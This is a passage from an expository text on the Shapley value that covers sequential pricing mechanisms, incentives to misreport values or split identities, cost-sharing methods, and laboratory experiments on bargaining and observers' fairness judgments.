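*Sequential Pricing Mechanisms for Surplus Division* (Funaki, Koriyama and colleagues, 2026) starts from people's preferences instead of a list of worths. In its example, two sisters, Sophia and Victoria, have inherited a firm and must decide what to do with it. Suppose they value three options as follows, in money.

| Option | Value to Sophia | Value to Victoria | Total |
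| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sell the firm | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Merge it with another | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Keep it | 0 | 7 | 7 |

One sister sets a price for each option, and the prices must add up to zero. The other sister can either accept the prices, choose an option and pay its price, or reject them all and choose an option without paying.

If Sophia sets the prices, she knows that Victoria can get 7 by rejecting them and keeping the firm. Sophia therefore sets a price of −2 for the merger, which means she pays Victoria 2, and a price of 1 for each of the other options. Victoria gets 7 from the merger and can't do better, and Sophia gets 4. If Victoria sets the prices, Sophia can get 9 by rejecting them and selling, so Victoria has to let her have 9 and gets only 2. The firm merges in both cases. If the sisters toss a coin to decide who sets the prices, Sophia averages 6.5 and Victoria 4.5.

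These averages are the Shapley values of a game in which Sophia is worth 9 alone, Victoria 7 alone, and the two together 11. Funaki and colleagues prove that the same holds for any number of players and options. They also add a round of bidding that gives the players these amounts for certain.

Sophia and Victoria never agree on how good any option is, so this is a partial answer to jh. But the result depends on unusually optimistic worths. Each sister's worth is what she would get if she alone made the decision, although they can't both do that, and 9 + 7 is more than the 11 they can reach together. If we instead assumed that the other sister would decide and would choose the option that hurt her most, each would be worth 0 alone and each Shapley value would be 5.5.

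The right to reject the prices also affects the division. In an earlier version by Echenique and Núñez, the second sister had to pay the price of whatever she chose. With the same preferences and merger, the average payoffs would then be 6 for Sophia and 5 for Victoria.

The sisters know each other's preferences, but the arbitrator who must approve the decision does not. Funaki and colleagues cite work by Aghion and others showing that a large class of procedures designed for players who know each other's preferences does not guarantee the intended outcome when the players' information is incomplete.

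### Reporting a false value

If only the players know what they would gain, a rule has to rely on what they report. Suppose a joint project needs both A and B, and would bring A a benefit of 10 and B a benefit of 6. The Shapley value splits the total equally, so A should pay B 2, leaving each with 8. If A reports a benefit of only 6, the two appear to gain equally, so A pays nothing and ends up with 10 instead of 8.

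B can do the same. If B reports 2 while A is honest, A pays 4 and B ends up with 10. If both understate their benefits by 4, the lies cancel and A pays 2, just as if both had been honest. But the lies can block a worthwhile project if the reports also decide whether it goes ahead. Suppose the project costs 10. The true benefits of 16 justify the cost, but the reported benefits total only 8, so the project doesn't happen.

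Could a cleverer rule make honesty the best policy? The economists Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed in the 1970s that there is a general limit. When people's valuations can be anything, no rule can do all of the following:

- choose the option with the highest total value every time
- make honesty best for each player, whatever the others report
- keep all payments within the group

A project that brings A 10 and costs B 8 shows the difficulty. It should go ahead, since it creates a surplus of 2. To keep A honest, we can charge it 8, the harm B reports. A then can't change the price by lying, and it will want the project only if its benefit is greater than 8. But if B receives the 8, it has a reason to exaggerate, since it could report a harm of 9 and collect 9. To keep both players honest, the 8 has to leave the group, so A ends up with 2 and B with −8, for a total of −6 instead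 of the surplus of 2.

Shapley's efficiency axiom fails here. Funaki and colleagues study payments of this type that do balance, among players who know each other's preferences. These lead to a different solution, which gives each player their counterfactual impact and then adjusts every share by the same amount so that the shares add up to the value being divided. For F, A and B, it would give 60, 30 and 0.

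Hervé Moulin and Scott Shenker avoided the impossibility by giving up the first requirement instead. In their setting, people report how much they would pay for a service, and those who receive it share the cost. Suppose a well costs 12 however many households use it, and three households value access at 7, 5 and 3.

1. Start with all three households and charge each its Shapley share of the cost, which is 4.
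2. The household that offered 3 drops out.
3. The other two would now pay 6 each, so the household that offered 5 drops out.
4. The last household would have to pay the full 12. It offered only 7, so nobody builds the well.

Nobody can gain by lying here, because a household's share never falls when another drops out. If the third household offered 4, it would pay 4 for water worth 3 to it. Moulin and Shenker showed that users can't gain by lying under this method whenever an extra user adds no more cost to a larger group than to a smaller one. Nor can groups gain by lying together if their members can't compensate one another. The drawback is that the well doesn't get built, although it is worth 15 in total and costs 12. Among the methods they considered that have these properties and cover the cost exactly, the one based on Shapley shares has the smallest worst-case loss.

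The protection against joint lies depends on players being unable to pay each other, but the Shapley value is usually used where they can. If all three households used the well, the first two would gain 3 and 1, while the third would lose 1. The first household could pay the third 2 to make a false offer of 4, and everyone would be better off than without a well. The lie would be an improvement in this case, but other joint lies might not be.

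Players can also misreport what smaller coalitions could make. If F and B claimed that they could make 60 without A, when they could really make only 30, each would gain 5 at A's expense, and A would find it hard to prove them wrong.

### One player under two names

The Shapley value is calculated from a list of players, and a player may be able to appear on it twice. Suppose three players can share a prize of 1 if they all agree, and get nothing otherwise. Each has a Shapley value of 1/3. If one of them poses as two people, both of whom must agree, each of the four apparent players gets 1/4, so the impostor collects 1/2.

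The other two players can also add a second name. There are then six apparent players and each real player gets 1/3 again, but any of them could still gain by adding a third name. In Sempere's example, an Indian state benefits in the same way without any deception, because counting the state as ten separate bodies reduces a charity's share of the credit.

Changing the formula doesn't help much, because every rule that satisfies symmetry and efficiency has this problem, including the nucleolus. When n players must all agree to win a prize, these two axioms alone give each player 1/n of it. A player who uses two names therefore gets 2/(n + 1), which is more than 1/n when n is at least 2. The list of worths doesn't distinguish two people from one person with two names.

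Splitting doesn't always benefit the player, however. Suppose three members of a committee have two votes each, and one of them secretly splits into two members with one vote each. The effect on that member's Shapley–Shubik index depends on the number of votes needed to pass a motion.

| Votes needed | Index before splitting | Combined index after splitting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
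| 5 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

With a threshold of six, everyone must agree, so both of the new names have a veto. If the threshold is five, the whole committee had to agree before the split, but afterwards the other two members need only one of the new names. Either name can then replace the other, and their combined power is half what it was before the split. Someone who doesn't know the threshold, or how many votes the others have, could easily lose power by splitting.

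Splitting can also harm people who take no part in it. In the earlier company with holdings of 50, 49 and 1, and a threshold of 51, suppose the holder of 49 splits into holders of 48 and 1. Their combined index stays at 1/6, but the original holder of one vote drops from 1/6 to 1/12, and the largest shareholder's index rises from 2/3 to 3/4.

The obvious defence is to check players' identities, which is practical for a few governments or registered charities, but it costs money and nobody can take part anonymously. Identity checks also can't settle whether a health ministry and its regional offices, all of which are real, count as one player or several.

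A second defence is to weight each player by something they can't multiply, such as the capital they have put in. A version of the bidding procedure leads to weighted Shapley values. When a prize requires everyone's agreement, these values divide it in proportion to the weights, so a player who splits into two names, each with half the weight, gains nothing. But two players who add exactly the same to every coalition may then get different shares. Somebody also has to choose and verify the weights, and players with opposed goals would have reason to dispute the choice.

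### What bargainers get

Laboratory experiments can test whether people end up near the Shapley value when each tries to earn as much as possible. The experimenters usually tell everyone what each coalition is worth and enforce any deal, so the subjects' only conflict is over money.

In 1954, Kalisch, Milnor, Nash and Nering published one of the earliest experiments. They told people their roles in a game, then let them talk freely, form coalitions and divide the proceeds. *Testing Axioms Against Human Reward Divisions in Cooperative Games* (d'Eon and Larson, 2020) reports that the groups of four to seven people often divided the money equally, and that powerful players rarely took advantage of their position. *An experiment on the Nash program* (Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues, 2022) adds that the outcomes depended on the players' personalities and where they sat at the table.

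The Shapley value did better in a 1977 experiment by Murnighan and Roth. They studied a monopolist facing two weaker players, a position like Lena's in the glove market, where the core gave her everything and the Shapley value gave her two-thirds. They varied how much the players could communicate and what they knew. In Chessa and colleagues' summary, the results over all these conditions were close to the Shapley value, although the players often leaned towards an equal split.

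In 2012, Nash published another experiment with Nagel, Ockenfels and Selten. Three people played the same game forty times, and in each round they could accept one player as an agent who would divide the coalition's earnings, including the agent's own share. The players could get the full amount only if they were willing to hand over this power. The more aggressive one player's demands were, the more aggressive the others became. Shinoda and Funaki later used the same coalition worths with a different procedure and found that the three players rarely all joined together, though a chat window could help them do so.

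When the game is repeated, players can punish greed in later rounds, a possibility the Shapley value doesn't take into account. The average division over forty rounds may therefore reflect players' fear of punishment as much as their contributions.

### Offers and demands in the laboratory

Chessa and colleagues tested procedures that in theory lead to the Shapley value. In one experiment, 80 students used Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure, in which a proposer offers shares to the others, and 96 used Eyal Winter's, in which players take turns saying how much they want. As soon as a coalition is worth enough to meet its members' demands, it can form and give them what they asked for. In equilibrium, each player demands what they add to the players still to speak. A draw picks the first speaker, and each player's demand, averaged over the draws, is their Shapley value.

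The students played in groups of four. Each played four different games twice, with new partners and a randomly assigned role in every round, and earned money from two rounds chosen at random. Offers led to full cooperation in 61.9% of cases and demands in only 40.1%. (In one of the games, a player contributed nothing to any coalition, and these figures count cooperation among the other three as full.)

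When the groups cooperated fully, the demand procedure came much closer to the Shapley value. The table shows the average payoffs from a game with a total of 200.

| | Shapley value | Average after offers | Average after demands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1 | 22.1 | 45.5 | 21.0 |
| Player 2 | 52.1 | 48.7 | 52.7 |
| Player 3 | 54.6 | 50.5 | 57.3 |
| Player 4 | 71.3 | 55.3 | 68.0 |

Proposers seem to have been reluctant to offer a weak player very little. The player who contributed nothing averaged 13 out of 100 under the offer procedure but got nothing under the demand procedure. The close match in the last column comes only from groups whose demands were compatible. More than half of the groups that made demands failed to cooperate fully, and these averages exclude their members' payoffs.

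Bargaining can fail when players state their demands in turn, because they can ask for more than there is, whereas a proposer has to divide the amount available. In *An experiment on demand commitment bargaining* (Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues, 2022), three versions of Winter's demand commitment procedure produced similar outcomes, even though two of them gave players a second period to bargain.

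### When people bid to propose

The bidding procedure should improve on a random draw because, in theory, it gives players their Shapley values every time, not just on average. Chessa and colleagues compared the two in the same four games, with 80 students using the bidding procedure and 84 using a random draw. All the responders decided at once, whereas in the original models they decide one after another.

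Bidding reduced earnings in the two games with a total of 200, where groups that bid earned 75% and 79% of what was available and groups with a random proposer earned 86% and 87%. The differences in the other two games were not statistically significant. Among the groups that cooperated fully, average payoffs were further from the Shapley value with bidding than with a random proposer in three games, and about equally far in the fourth.

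In equilibrium, the players' bids should tie, so that the proposer is chosen at random. In the laboratory, however, the player in the strongest role became the first proposer 62 times and the player in the weakest role 21 times. Proposers who won the bidding tried to keep, net of their bids, an average of 38% more than their Shapley value, compared with about 19% for proposers chosen by a draw. The other players were more likely to refuse such proposals, and a refusal usually cost the group money.

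Chessa and colleagues suggest that winning an auction may make people feel entitled to a reward, or that the highest bidders may be the people keenest to exploit the proposer's position. The comparison is imperfect because responders saw everyone's offer under the random draw but only their own under bidding. But differences in how much the proposers asked for explain most of the extra refusals, so the winners' greed seems to be the main problem.

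This result is discouraging for the use of a bidding stage among people with opposed interests. The theory relies on players foreseeing that an advantage they buy at the right price gives them no net gain, but real bidders may treat the price as a cost to recover from the others.

### What observers think is fair

People with nothing to gain from a division may judge it differently from the people bargaining over it. In *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, de Clippel and Rozen (2020) asked such observers to divide money among three others. In one of their examples, three musicians can earn $900 together. Musicians 1 and 2 could earn $800 as a duo, 1 and 3 $600, and 2 and 3 $400. Nobody can perform alone. The Shapley values are $400, $300 and $200.

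In the main version of the experiment, three subjects in each session answered a quiz and earned electronic baskets of objects, which were worth money only in combination. The observers saw what each combination was worth and divided the total in seven games. At the end, the experimenters picked one decision by one observer at random and paid the three recipients accordingly. The observers' pay didn't depend on what they chose.

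On average, the observers chose a mixture of an equal split and the Shapley value, with about 37% of the weight on the Shapley value. For the musicians, this would mean about $337, $300 and $263. The average choices were consistent with symmetry and additivity but not with the null-player axiom, because the observers gave money even to recipients who added nothing to any coalition. Under the 37% mixture, such a recipient would get 63% of an equal share.

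The result hardly changed when the experimenters handed out the baskets at random instead of as quiz prizes. Observers apparently thought that a person who made a group more productive should get more, even if that was luck. In a third version, the observers read about the musicians themselves, with no real recipients, and the weight on the Shapley value was about one and a half times as large. People can judge fairness differently for the same list of worths, depending on the story that comes with it.

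In all these games, a person alone was worth nothing. D'Eon and Larson changed this and got a different result. They asked online participants to divide 60 pieces of gold among three characters who had played a video game together. After removing careless answers, they had 75 participants in one experiment and 74 in another.

At least a third of the participants in the first experiment chose an equal split in every game. The others paid close attention to what each character could earn alone. In two of the games, for instance, the Shapley values were 30, 15 and 15. When the characters could earn 40, 10 and 10 alone, 14 participants divided the gold in roughly those amounts. Only 3 did when the characters could earn 15, 0 and 0 alone and differences in what pairs could earn kept the Shapley values the same.

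The second experiment included games in which the solo earnings were misleading. In one, Alice and Bob could each earn 10 alone and Charlie nothing. Alice and Bob could make 30 together, Alice and Charlie 40, and Bob and Charlie 10. The Shapley values are again 30, 15 and 15, because Charlie makes up for his low solo earnings by working well with Alice. Most participants gave Alice and Bob equal shares and Charlie less, or divided the gold equally among all three. In four of the six games of this type, nobody chose the Shapley value. The choices also didn't fit a mixture of the Shapley value and an equal split, and they violated both additivity and the null-player axiom.
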